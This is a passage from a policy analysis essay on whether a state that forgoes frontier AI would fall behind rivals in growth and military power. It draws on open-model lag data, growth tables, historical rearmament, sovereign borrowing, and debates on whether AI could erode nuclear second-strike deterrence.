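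The postwar record also shows that a large gap can close. Japan and South Korea made up most of their distance from American income per person, and China, which started later, has made up a good part of it. Davidson attributes this to how easy it is to adopt technologies that others have already developed. But catching up took decades, and these countries were free to buy foreign machines and learn from them. A client that had promised not to use frontier AI could not catch up this way while the promise lasted.

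### How far behind the available models are

For AI models, the lag is a matter of months. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the measurements. In October 2025 the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months on an index that combines many benchmarks, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. It was about seven months in a September test on photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. FutureSearch reports that a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a lag of eight months.

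No developer has recently kept a long lead. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023, but since then Epoch AI has found no lead longer than a little over three months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Patents are apparently a poor guide to how fast AI spreads, since by WIPO's patent measure China reuses less than 5 percent of novel American technologies within five years.

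Older capabilities also become cheap quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. Other estimates it cites range from a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of a given frontier model within a year.

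The strongest open models on Epoch AI's list in May 2026 came from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. A client that feared China but relied on these models would depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing them openly. Alibaba, another Chinese company, already offers some of its models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

### What could keep followers behind

The lags are also measured only against models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's list includes a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that the company had not released, but gives it no score. If developers keep their strongest models for themselves or for approved customers, the true lag is longer than the measured one. Governments can also restrict access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it briefly cut off all foreigners from two leading models. Restricted access would deprive a client's companies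 of the models and its engineers of the outputs that help them build substitutes.

Computing power is harder to copy than software. Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive, even though the price of any fixed level of capability is falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country that started training them in five years would pay about 500 times as much as one starting today. Running the models also takes chips, and demand for their output seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a client could download a free model and still be unable to run enough copies of it to matter. Even China, which has capable models and its own chip industry, is short of the largest data centres' capacity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent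 of the computing capacity of the world's largest, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports.

The most serious threat to catching up is AI that speeds up AI research. According to Latham-Proença, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. If progress became four times as fast, a four-month lag would equal sixteen months of progress at the old speed. Davidson thinks the first company to automate its research could make a burst of progress and then use its advantage to buy most of the world's computing power.

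Followers with good AI should also be able to copy new technology faster. But a country without good AI would copy at human speed, and a new machine might be obsolete by the time the country's engineers understood it. The lag of open models has grown by only about a month since October 2025, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a sudden change once research is largely automated.

On this evidence, a rich country with access to chips and foreign models is unlikely to fall far behind just because it trained no models of its own. Past delays in adoption also involved technologies with ordinary payoffs, and a country that saw its neighbours growing at 10 or 18 percent a year would have far stronger reasons to hurry. The outlook is much worse for a country that lacks the chips or has promised not to use the models.

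### Three ways of forgoing frontier AI

The table shows how many times larger an economy becomes if it adopts AI immediately rather than late or never. It uses the central case of the detachment-window model, in which the leading economies automate fully within 15 years.

| Years since the takeoff began | Six months late | Ten years late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
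| 15 | 1.08 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 1.08 | 5.0 | 14 |

A client that gives up only training is roughly in the six-month column, because it can buy foreign models or download open ones. Its gap grows to about 8 percent and stays there. It would also have to pay foreign AI companies, which could cost it more than the delay if one company had a monopoly. Its position is sound as long as it can get both models and chips.

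The last column shows a client that does not use frontier AI at all. Its gap widens for as long as the promise and the fast growth last. After five years the client is only 4 percent behind, which is easy to mistake for ordinary bad luck, but after twenty it is behind by a factor of six. If AI only ever assists office workers, the gap remains far smaller.

A client state that ended its promise to abstain from frontier AI would benefit, but not immediately. By then machines would be cheaper than workers for most tasks, so a rich client could automate as fast as it could build or import the equipment. Once it had automated, its growth would match the leaders' and the gap would stop widening. To close the gap, it would have to grow faster than they did, as Japan did after the Second World War, perhaps by copying designs that had taken the leaders years to develop. This would be much easier if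 the leaders had slowed down by then. The client would fall behind for good only if it abstained indefinitely or the leaders had taken something that nobody could copy.

If the client uses only the AI that others permit, the outcome depends on the kind of limit. A fixed delay in access keeps the gap constant. In the same full-automation scenario, a client that received each American model a year after release would end up about 15 percent behind. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so if the client's rival was China, the client would be about five months behind it.

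A fixed ceiling is much more dangerous. If the protector never raised the level of capability it allowed, the client would fall further behind with every new generation of models. A ban on whole fields of use would have a similar effect. If the treaty excluded robotics or scientific research, for example, the client might be able to automate only three quarters of the tasks that the leaders automated. In Latham-Proença's model, the client would then grow at 12.1 percent a year and the leaders at 18 percent, so the leaders' economies would double in size relative to the client's about every twelve years. The client would still be growing more than twice as fast as China does today, which might make it hard to persuade anyone at home that the treaty was a problem.

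## How wealth becomes military power

A richer rival is dangerous to the client only if it converts its wealth into usable forces. This conversion is not automatic, and it takes time. Data in *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a study by the American research institute RAND, show that Japan spent more on its armed forces than the United States did in 1939, although the American economy was more than thirteen times as large. By 1944 the United States was devoting about two fifths of its output to the war, and Japan was losing.

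### The steps of conversion

Wealth becomes military power in several steps, and some of it is lost at each one. A state taxes or borrows part of its economy's output and spends part of that money on defence. It then has to turn the money into weapons and trained people, and commanders have to use them well.

How much a government can tax depends on how much people have left after feeding themselves. A poor country with a huge population can have a large economy and very little to spare. Its government also needs officials to find and collect the surplus. A government that collects 30 percent of output in taxes and spends 10 percent of its revenue on defence has 3 percent of output for its forces. One that collects only 5 percent would have to spend 60 percent of its revenue on defence to match that. Building a tax system takes decades, but a state that already has one can raise its rates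 within a year or two and borrow even faster.

Defence then competes for public money with pensions, hospitals and interest on the national debt. A government can change the split in a single budget if it feels threatened, but may otherwise leave it alone for a generation.

Turning wealth into military forces can take years. Much of a defence budget goes on pay, fuel and repairs rather than new weapons. Arms factories need machine tools, explosives and skilled workers, and a rush of orders may raise prices before it raises output. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, but the plant didn't reach its peak rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Developing experienced officers takes even longer, because an army can't hire a colonel from outside and has to wait fifteen or twenty years for a lieutenant to become one.

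Skill in using forces is the hardest part of military power to buy. China under the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, had trouble with nearly every step of turning wealth into military power. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China had the world's largest economy in 1839, several times the size of Britain's. Yet most of its people farmed to feed themselves, the state collected only a few percent of output, and China lost the First Opium War to a British expedition. In 1894 it went to war with Japan, whose economy was also much smaller. By then China owned two German-built battleships more powerful than anything in the Japanese navy. But its fleets answered to different regional officials, most of the southern ships stayed out of the war, and China lost again.

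Cases like this led the political scientist Michael Beckley to propose a different measure of national power in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. A country of a billion people producing $1,000 each and a country of 50 million producing $20,000 each both have a GDP of $1 trillion, but the second scores twenty times as high because far less of its output goes on keeping its people alive. Beckley tested the measure on wars and lesser military disputes between states over roughly two centuries. It predicted the winner more often than either GDP alone or the index political scientists normally use, which combines figures such as population, steel production and number of soldiers.

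Beckley's result makes a growth gap look worse for the client. If two countries have equal populations and one economy becomes 4.5 times as large as the other, the richer country scores about 20 times as high on Beckley's measure. This doesn't mean it has 20 times the military power, because the measure was tested on who wins, not by how much. The richer side also sometimes loses, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Still, the client can take less comfort from the example of Qing China, which had a large economy but was poor per head. A rival that grows through AI would be getting richer per head, and that kind of growth has been associated with winning.

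### How forces build up

Armed forces are a stock that a state accumulates over many years, like its roads. A simple equation describes how the stock changes:

F(next year) = (1 − d) × F(this year) + s × Y

Here F is the value of the state's forces, d is the fraction that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, s is the share of output spent on defence and Y is output. The equation overstates investment in forces by treating all defence spending as if it bought something lasting, but it shows why forces lag behind wealth.

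Suppose the client and the rival start out equal after both have grown at 2 percent a year for a long time. Each spends 2 percent of its output on defence, and a tenth of its forces wears out each year. The rival's growth then jumps to 10 percent while the client's stays the same.

| Year | Rival's output relative to the client's | Rival's forces relative to the client's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
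| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

In year 20, the rival's lead in forces is about as large as its lead in output was six or seven years earlier. A client that watched only the military balance would therefore notice the rival's growing advantage late. After five years, it would see a rival with 9 percent more forces, although the rival's economy would already be 46 percent larger.

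The lag also protects the client only while the rival keeps its defence share at 2 percent. If both economies started at 100, the rival's output in year 20 is 673 and the client's whole stock of forces is worth about 25. By spending 10 percent of its output on defence for one year, the rival could buy forces worth 2.7 times the client's stock. Its factories probably couldn't deliver all of that in a year, but they wouldn't need many years.

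### Whether growing states arm

Castillo and colleagues asked whether growth leads states to spend more on their forces. They studied France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States between 1870 and 1939, when all five industrialised. For each country, they ran regressions to explain military spending using the previous year's spending, output and growth, and the number of soldiers in rival states. In a second set of regressions, they replaced the number of soldiers with other powers' military spending.

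The best predictor of a country's military spending was usually its spending the year before. Output and growth had no consistent effect. In the second set, for example, higher output was associated with higher spending in France and lower spending in Japan. Castillo and colleagues also cite two earlier tests, in which growth raised military spending in only nine of 55 countries and six of 77.

They then divided the historical period into three parts and looked for each country's motives in each part. Fear of other states helped drive military spending in 12 of the 15 episodes. Ambition, which growth can feed, was a motive in nine, but after 1890 it always appeared alongside fear. The motive matters when trying to restrain a rising state, because a military build-up meant to deter an ambitious rival may start an arms race if that rival is acting out of fear.

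These results are weaker evidence against conversion than they appear. The data are patchy, and for Russia the researchers had to use iron and steel production in place of output. Military spending also changes slowly, so a regression that includes the previous year's spending can easily miss a gradual effect of growth.

A fast-growing rival can outspend the client without raising the share of output it spends on defence. Before the First World War, Germany generally spent 2 to 3 percent of its output on its forces, and France 3 to 4 percent. But between 1872 and 1913 German output grew 2.7-fold, while French output did not quite double. By the turn of the century Germany was spending more than France in absolute terms.

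The United States is the best example of a state that got rich and didn't arm. Its output rose from about $75 billion in 1870 to almost $425 billion in 1913, in 1982 prices, and it spent less than 1 percent of output on its forces in peacetime. But it could turn that wealth into military power when it wanted to fight, so a client that hopes its rival will also stay lightly armed has little reason to count on it if circumstances change.

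In theory, faster growth can also lower military spending in the long run. If two equally strong states could seize all of each other's output and neither looked beyond the present, each would spend half of its own output on arms. If they look ahead, they can agree to spend less, with each threatening to return to all-out arming if the other cheats. Faster growth strengthens this threat because a state that cheated would lose a share of a much richer future. With enough growth and patience, they could disarm completely.

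The argument is weaker for a client because it relies on two equal states that both expect to grow. As a rival outgrows the client, it has less to fear from the client's return to all-out arming, so that threat loses force just when the client needs it.

Records of wars between 1816 and 2007 suggest that states with larger economies than their opponents spend a smaller share of output on their forces, once income per head is taken into account. But the effect is modest, with each doubling of relative size associated with a share 7 to 9 percent lower. A state with an economy 18 times as large as its opponent's might spend 1.3 to 1.5 percent of output instead of 2 percent. If the opponent still spent 2 percent, the larger state would outspend it by at least twelve to one.

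### Borrowing to arm quickly

A state that can borrow can spend before its taxes come in. Britain's good credit with lenders across Europe helped it pay for the wars against Napoleon. In *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege*, Pflueger and Yared (2025) argue that strong states borrow more cheaply, which lets them buy more arms and become stronger still.

In the simplest version of their model, two states sell bonds and spend the proceeds on their forces. A state that loses a war can't repay its debts. The price investors pay for a bond that promises one dollar is

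q = 1 − p + p × v × w

where p is the chance of war, w is the state's chance of winning it, and v is how much more investors value a dollar in wartime than in peacetime. Take a 10 percent chance of war and suppose that investors value wartime dollars twice as highly. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning gets $1.06 for each dollar it promises to repay, and its opponent gets 94 cents. (The stronger state gets more than a dollar because its bonds also work as insurance.) The stronger state can spend the difference on more weapons, which raises its chance of winning and the price of its bonds again.

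History fits this fairly well. American government borrowing became cheaper than British borrowing around the First World War, as military leadership passed from Britain to the United States, and stayed cheaper for decades. Since 1980, the gap between what the United States and other rich countries pay to borrow has tended to widen when international tension rises. In the ten years after the Second World War, inflation averaged 4 percent in the United States and 33 percent in the defeated countries, so people who had lent to the defeated countries lost most of their money.

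This is bad for a client, because investors start to doubt that it will survive just when it most needs to borrow. Ukrainian bonds fell even further than Russian ones after the 2022 invasion. Among countries outside the war, yields rose more in Finland and Poland than in Germany, and more in Germany than in the United States.

Pflueger and Yared give both states the same tax revenue, so their model is about military strength rather than wealth. But the most a state can borrow in the model is proportional to its revenue. If a rival had 4.5 times the client's revenue and equally trusting lenders, it could borrow 4.5 times as much even before its bonds fetched a better price. Lenders may also lend against expected growth, which would let a fast-growing rival spend some of its future wealth on arms now.

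The advantage isn't always secure. When states can borrow only moderate amounts, whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead, and only a war can reverse the order. When they can borrow a great deal, investors' expectations can become self-fulfilling. If enough investors believe the weaker state will win, they lend to it cheaply, it arms, and it wins without a war. A client might conceivably benefit from this, but planning on it would be strange, especially for a state that has given up the technology that most excites investors.

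### European rearmament since 2022

Europe is a useful test of how long it takes to turn wealth into military power, because it has rich economies, working tax systems, an arms industry and, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a strong motive. Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces three days after the invasion began. In March 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its limits on borrowing.

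Defence spending has risen since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though not at once. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), European members and Canada raised their core defence spending by nearly 20 percent in 2025. CFR's *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* puts the rise in Europe's military spending that year at 14 percent. NATO members have agreed to spend 3.5 percent of output on core defence and another 1.5 percent on related investments by 2035. NATO expects five of its 32 members to reach the 3.5 percent target in 2026, more than four years after the invasion.

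Gulf Times' *Nato defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that European members and Canada are to add $258 billion in spending, but that several big countries are lagging. CFR warns that continued rearmament could permanently raise borrowing costs, or even cause a crisis, unless growth picks up or governments raise taxes or cut other spending. European governments are therefore reaching the limits on how much they can borrow after only a few years, even though their defence budgets are still small by Cold War standards.

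Weapons deliveries have lagged behind funding. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but delivered only about half of them by the deadline. In June 2026, Pakistan Today's *Nato pushes defence industry to raise weapons output* (2026) reported that rising budgets were still not turning quickly into weapons and ammunition, and that officials wanted Europe to expand its factories and learn from Ukraine's wartime industry.

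Even if the factories kept up, the stock equation implies that forces would grow slowly at first. If one of the states in the example above raised defence spending by 20 percent, its forces would grow by 4.4 percent in the first year instead of 2 percent, and it would take many such years to change a military balance.

Europe's experience agrees with the RAND study in one respect. The euro area's economy is growing by less than 1 percent a year, which can hardly explain a jump of 14 or 20 percent in military spending. Fear of Russia and doubt about American protection explain it much better. For a client, this means that a rival's budget and factories are the evidence of what it is building, since the size of its economy shows only what it could build. At today's pace, a client would probably have several years between the first signs of a build-up and the finished forces in which to arm,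 borrow or find new allies.

### What AI could change

AI could shorten those years, because some military capability is now software. A tank brigade takes years to equip and train, but a government can use a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems as soon as the model is ready, and can run as many copies as it has chips for. The same companies and data centres serve civilian customers the rest of the time. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI already exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. They suggest measuring how long a government would take to bring its country's computing power into service for a national purpose once it had decided to do so. A country with less computing power might do better in a crisis than one with more if its computing is better connected to its armed forces.

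AI could also save time in factories. European shell production has been slow partly because building plants and training workers takes time. If robots that could do most physical jobs ran a country's civilian factories, the government might switch those factories from cars to drones mainly by changing the robots' instructions. The factories would still need explosives, special materials and tested designs. Even so, this change would worry a client most, because it would turn a rival's whole manufacturing economy into something close to a reserve arms industry.

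Armies could also need fewer people. The share of Europeans serving in armed forces rose for about nine hundred years, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since, as rich states replaced soldiers with equipment. As an economy becomes more productive, wages rise, which makes equipment cheaper relative to soldiers. Autonomous weapons would continue this trend, and a country's population would then limit its forces much less.

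Replacing soldiers with machines could benefit a small, rich client with few young people, if it were allowed to use the technology. Otherwise, it would keep paying rising wages to soldiers while its rival bought machines at falling prices. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also warned that AI could make war politically easier. Voters might accept the loss of thousands of drones in a war of choice, even if they would not accept thousands of deaths.

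AI might even improve the use of forces, the step at which Qing China failed badly. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps, in which a move such as reorganising supply lines looks attractive at first and turns out badly only several moves later. A side that can plan further ahead can set traps that its opponent can't see. This advantage would arrive suddenly, once one side could plan just far enough ahead, and counting tanks or comparing budgets would not reveal it beforehand.

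Faster science would also affect the wear term in the stock equation, because equipment would go out of date and lose value sooner. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. In that scenario, by the time the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's working life.

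If 30 percent of each state's forces became obsolete every year instead of 10 percent, the rival in the earlier example would have 1.7 times the client's forces after ten years, rather than 1.4 times, and 3.6 times after twenty years, rather than 2.7. Forces would follow wealth more closely because old weapons would make up less of each state's forces. A weaker state would also find it harder to catch up by building up its forces gradually, which in Pflueger and Yared's model is easier when military equipment lasts.

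### Why armed forces may adopt AI slowly

The history of other general-purpose technologies, those useful in almost every part of an economy, counts against all this. In *Engines of Power*, which uses electricity as its main case, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that such technologies change armed forces broadly but after a long delay, and that much of the effect is indirect. Electricity gave armies radios and searchlights, but it also made the factories that supplied them more productive. On this view, AI is more like electricity than a new kind of missile, and armed forces will need a long time to work out how to use it.

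People who have run armed forces tend to agree about the delay. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well militaries absorb it. He compared them to a guest at a feast, saying that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Another interviewee thought that officials had enough information about AI but did not yet believe it in their gut.

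Governments may also struggle to get the technology from the companies that own it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Segal contrasts this with China, where the Communist Party is clearly in charge and has spent a decade building channels to move civilian technology into the armed forces. If he is right, companies would hinder China less than the United States in turning a lead in output into military power. That would be bad news for a client that fears China and relies on the United States. But the Pentagon's use of Claude in a war during the dispute suggests that the American armed forces can absorb AI.

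The delay that Ding and Dafoe describe is a good reason to doubt that a growth gap would upset the military balance within five years, but a much weaker reason to doubt it over twenty. They also expect the advantage to go to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology, which a client that had promised not to use frontier AI would lack. It would have no experienced engineers, no companies to turn to and no officers who had grown up with the tools, and it would have to start its own long adjustment when its rival was finishing.

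### What it would cost to keep up

Suppose the client has to match its rival's military spending without the protector's help. The table shows the share of output the client would have to spend after twenty years if its economy grows at 2 percent a year and the rival's at 4, 10 or 18 percent.

| Size of rival's economy relative to client's | To match a rival that spends 2% | To match a rival that spends 4% | To spend a third as much as a rival that spends 2% |
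|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 4.5 times | 9% | 18% | 3% |
| 18 times | 37% | 74% | 12% |

In the first row, the client has a budget problem like the one European governments are struggling with now. In the second, it would have to spend 9 percent of its output on defence, which countries have managed for long periods when they felt threatened. The United States spent about that much in some years of the 1950s and 1960s. The client could do this without becoming poorer than it is today, since its economy would have grown by about half in twenty years.

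In the third row, however, the client would have to spend 37 percent of its output on its forces. It would have to run its economy permanently as if it were in a world war, and it would have slightly less left for everything else than it has today. Japan spent almost a quarter of its output on its forces during its war with Russia in 1904 and 1905, and more than a quarter in 1938, after invading China. The United States stayed below 15 percent even at the height of the First World War. If the rival then raised its spending from 2 to 4 percent, which its citizens might barely notice, the client would need to spend 74 percent.

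The last column is more hopeful, because a client doesn't always need to match its rival. Water, mountains and prepared defences can let a smaller force hold out against a larger one, and the rival may need some of its forces elsewhere. If a third of the rival's spending were enough, a client facing an economy 4.5 times as large would need to spend only 3 percent of its output on defence. Against an economy 18 times as large, it would need to spend 12 percent, which is painful but possible.

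All these figures also assume that a dollar buys both sides the same amount of military power. A client with lower wages might get more soldiers for its money. But if the rival bought autonomous weapons from automated factories, and the client had promised not to build either, the client would be weaker even if it spent as much as the rival.

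## Whether nuclear weapons break the link between wealth and power

North Korea is very weak by the measures in the previous section. It has less than half as many people as South Korea, and the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times as large as its own. But it has nuclear weapons, and the two richer countries still have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. If nuclear weapons can offset a thousandfold difference in wealth, a growth gap of 4.5 or 18 times may not matter much.

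### Why a poor nuclear state can hold off a rich one

Armies once generally had to win a war before they could destroy the enemy's cities. As the economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s, nuclear weapons allow a country that is losing on the battlefield to destroy the winner's cities. To deter an invasion, a country needs a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive an attack and reach their targets. Once it has that, a richer enemy can buy more tanks, aircraft and warheads without gaining any power to conquer it.

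The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not stop nuclear weapons from weakening the link between wealth and power. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appeared in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid a richer opponent. For example, Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

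*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the attacker's decision. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the strike itself. The attacker's wealth does not appear in the formula. It helps only if it can buy a higher π or a lower D. If the strike itself costs nothing, the formula gives these results:

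| Chance of a fully disarming strike | How large the prize must be, relative to the damage from retaliation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times |
| 50% | equal |
| 90% | one ninth |
| 99% | about one hundredth |

In the last row, a leader who stood to lose ten cities but had a 99 percent chance of losing none would need a prize worth only a tenth of a city to justify the risk. Real leaders are probably more cautious than a formula based on average outcomes implies, but deterrence also depends on leaders never being able to know that π is 99 percent.

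### What this means for a client without nuclear weapons

A client without nuclear weapons can't retaliate for itself. If its rival has them, the client's safety depends on the protector's willingness to risk its own cities. A growth gap between client and protector need not change that. If the client's economy shrank from a tenth of the protector's to a hundredth, the protector's submarines would carry the same warheads as before, and the rival's cities would be just as exposed to them. (Whether the protector would still want to take the risk is a separate question.)

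The protector could even fall well behind the rival economically and still deter it. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet Winter-Levy notes that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia considers vital.

But the client's protection is weaker than North Korea's, because in Fearon's auction the rival can expect the protector to bid less for an ally than in its own defense. Fearon also limits the claim to conquest of nuclear-armed states. He expects AI to help armies take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. It may also help them take places that a nuclear-armed state doesn't consider vital. The client's territory could fall into either group if the protector hesitated.

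### How a lead in AI could weaken retaliation

If only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles. It could also combine these methods, since missile defences would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

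Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find because they are quiet, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also describes satellites with lasers that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow a submarine once a satellite had found it. An attacker would have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

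Missiles on trucks are easier to find. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and AI could search the backlog for launchers. Even approximate locations would help an attacker with a limited number of warheads a great deal, because they would shrink the area it has to bomb.

An attacker might target command systems, using AI to break into the networks that detect an attack or carry the order to retaliate. This would probably only delay the order, but an hour's delay could give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons. The defender may also have planned for the loss of its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the authority to launch.

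Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon's main answer is that the defender would react, and could do so in many ways even without advanced AI. It can build decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improved, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into the United States, so a desperate state might smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, a country could keep its missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy ships could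 not hunt them.

Several of these measures are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, trucks that look like launchers, and recordings of submarines played through underwater loudspeakers. AI could also improve such tricks. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound of a submarine, and that forged images could corrupt the attacker's satellite feeds.

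Fearon also argues that no attacker could be confident of success, because thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose a strike had a thousand independent steps and all of them had to work. If each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, the strike would succeed about 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, that would rise to about 90 percent. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the attacker would have to rely on its engineers' estimates of how much. A more capable AI could produce better simulations, but the president still couldn't check them against a real attack.

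Delaney largely agrees in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, arguing that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state win from one that lets it win with negligible losses. A state with only the first kind could lose several cities in a war with a nuclear-armed enemy.

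### Could the attacker simply outspend the defender?

Pimpale's article, published nine months after Fearon's, is the most direct challenge to the idea that countermeasures are cheap, although it doesn't mention Fearon. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been unaffordable, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always build more. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the other side has no such AI, building more missiles becomes a losing strategy.

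The example involves a larger saving than the forecast. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Cutting it to $100,000 would require a hundredfold saving.

Even a tenfold saving is hard to get from Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of the American launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by half to two thirds. For a tenfold saving, the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects bought-in components to become much cheaper, citing a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Military products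 also involve more paperwork than commercial ones. So cutting costs by a factor of two or three seems quite plausible if AI can do the office work, but a factor of ten needs either robots, which Pimpale leaves out, or very large savings on components.

However, a rich state may not need cheaper interceptors if its economy has outgrown its opponent's by enough. With an economy 18 times as large, it can spend $10 to counter every $1 the opponent spends on missiles and still give up a smaller share of its output. If the opponent spent 1 percent of its output, the rich state would spend less than 0.6 percent. With an economy only 1.5 times as large, it would spend almost 7 percent.

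North Korea may be the first nuclear-armed state whose deterrent is weakened by a richer rival's spending. According to Winter-Levy, a planned American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That averages about $175 billion a year, which is several times North Korea's annual output and a little over half a percent of America's.

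There are still good reasons to doubt that a richer country could buy a reliable defense against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth when it took off. Even at $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost more than $160 million per missile. North Korea could also launch several missiles from the same place at once, and interceptors would not stop a bomb delivered in a shipping container.

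### Who could adapt in time

How long countermeasures would work depends on whether the defender can adapt as fast as the attacker improves. Building thousands of satellites takes years and is visible to everyone, but the defender might not know that the attacker had better software for analysing existing intelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think sudden progress in AI could therefore create dangerous periods before the defender adapts. A mild precedent is the American navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, which was at times quite good but never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years.

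*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop AI and protect its weapons better. By this reasoning, China is probably safe from an American lead because it has its own AI industry. Russia has many warheads but little AI, and could decline until it was vulnerable to political collapse. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed.

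This amendment to Fearon's argument is plausible, at least for a gap that keeps widening for decades. It also makes building nuclear weapons a less reliable fallback for a client, because a client without frontier AI would be in the most exposed group. But a guarantee relies on the protector's weapons. If the protector and the rival both have frontier AI and neither gets far ahead, Fearon's argument applies to them almost fully.

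A strike that destroys only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal could matter too. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of the weapons would make little difference, because the remaining 10 percent would still be catastrophic. But American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a country able to limit the damage can make more believable threats. If they are right, a protector with a lead in AI could make a more credible promise to fight for its client, which would make its guarantee more valuable. A lead for the rival would reduce the guarantee's value, because the protector would have more to fear.

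### When leaders fear a first strike

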